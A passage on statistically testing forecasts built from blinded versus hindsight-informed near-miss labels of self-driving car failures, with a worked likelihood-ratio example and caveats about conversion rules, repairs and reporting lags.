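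The forecast should concern events that happen often enough to count. A year without a catastrophe has a 52% chance under the forecast of 0.65 catastrophes a year and an 82% chance under the forecast of 0.20, so one such year barely distinguishes them. It would take almost seven such years to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Forecasts of less serious outcomes, such as pedestrians injured by self-driving cars, could be tested sooner.

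The team should make one forecast from blinded codes and another from informed codes, which use everything known by 1 January 2027. Neither set may use later information. Suppose coders label 36 self-driving car failures as near misses when blinded and 60 when informed. Under a rule the team fixed in advance, every three near misses predict one injured pedestrian in the following year, provided the cars drive the same distance.

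| | Blinded codes | Informed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss labels | 36 | 60 |
| Predicted injuries in 2027 | 12 | 20 |
| Actual injuries in 2027 | 13 | 13 |

If injuries occur independently at a steady rate, the blinded forecast made this result

$$\left(\frac{12}{20}\right)^{13} \times e^{20-12} \approx 3.9$$

times as likely as the informed forecast did. That is modest evidence for the blinded codes, and a few more years or several cities would make it stronger.

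This test can show which codes are better, which a comparison of two groups of coders can't. If informed codes predict later injuries better, the coders learned something real from the later evidence, but if those codes predict worse, the extra labels were probably hindsight.

The rule of one injury for every three near misses could be wrong, and a wrong rule can make the better codes look worse. With a rule of one injury for every five, the informed codes would have predicted 12 injuries and the blinded codes about 7. A team can reduce this problem by also testing whether the codes rank companies or car models correctly. If the car models with the most near-miss labels in 2026 injure the most people per mile in 2027, the labels contain useful information even if the predicted total is wrong.

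Repairs complicate the test, as they did for nuclear power. A company that sees 60 near misses on 1 January may fix the fault by March, and the injuries this prevents will count against the forecast. The team should record the date of each major repair and score the months before it separately. It should also wait a fixed time, perhaps six months, before counting the year's injuries, because reports of December's accidents may not reach a database until spring.
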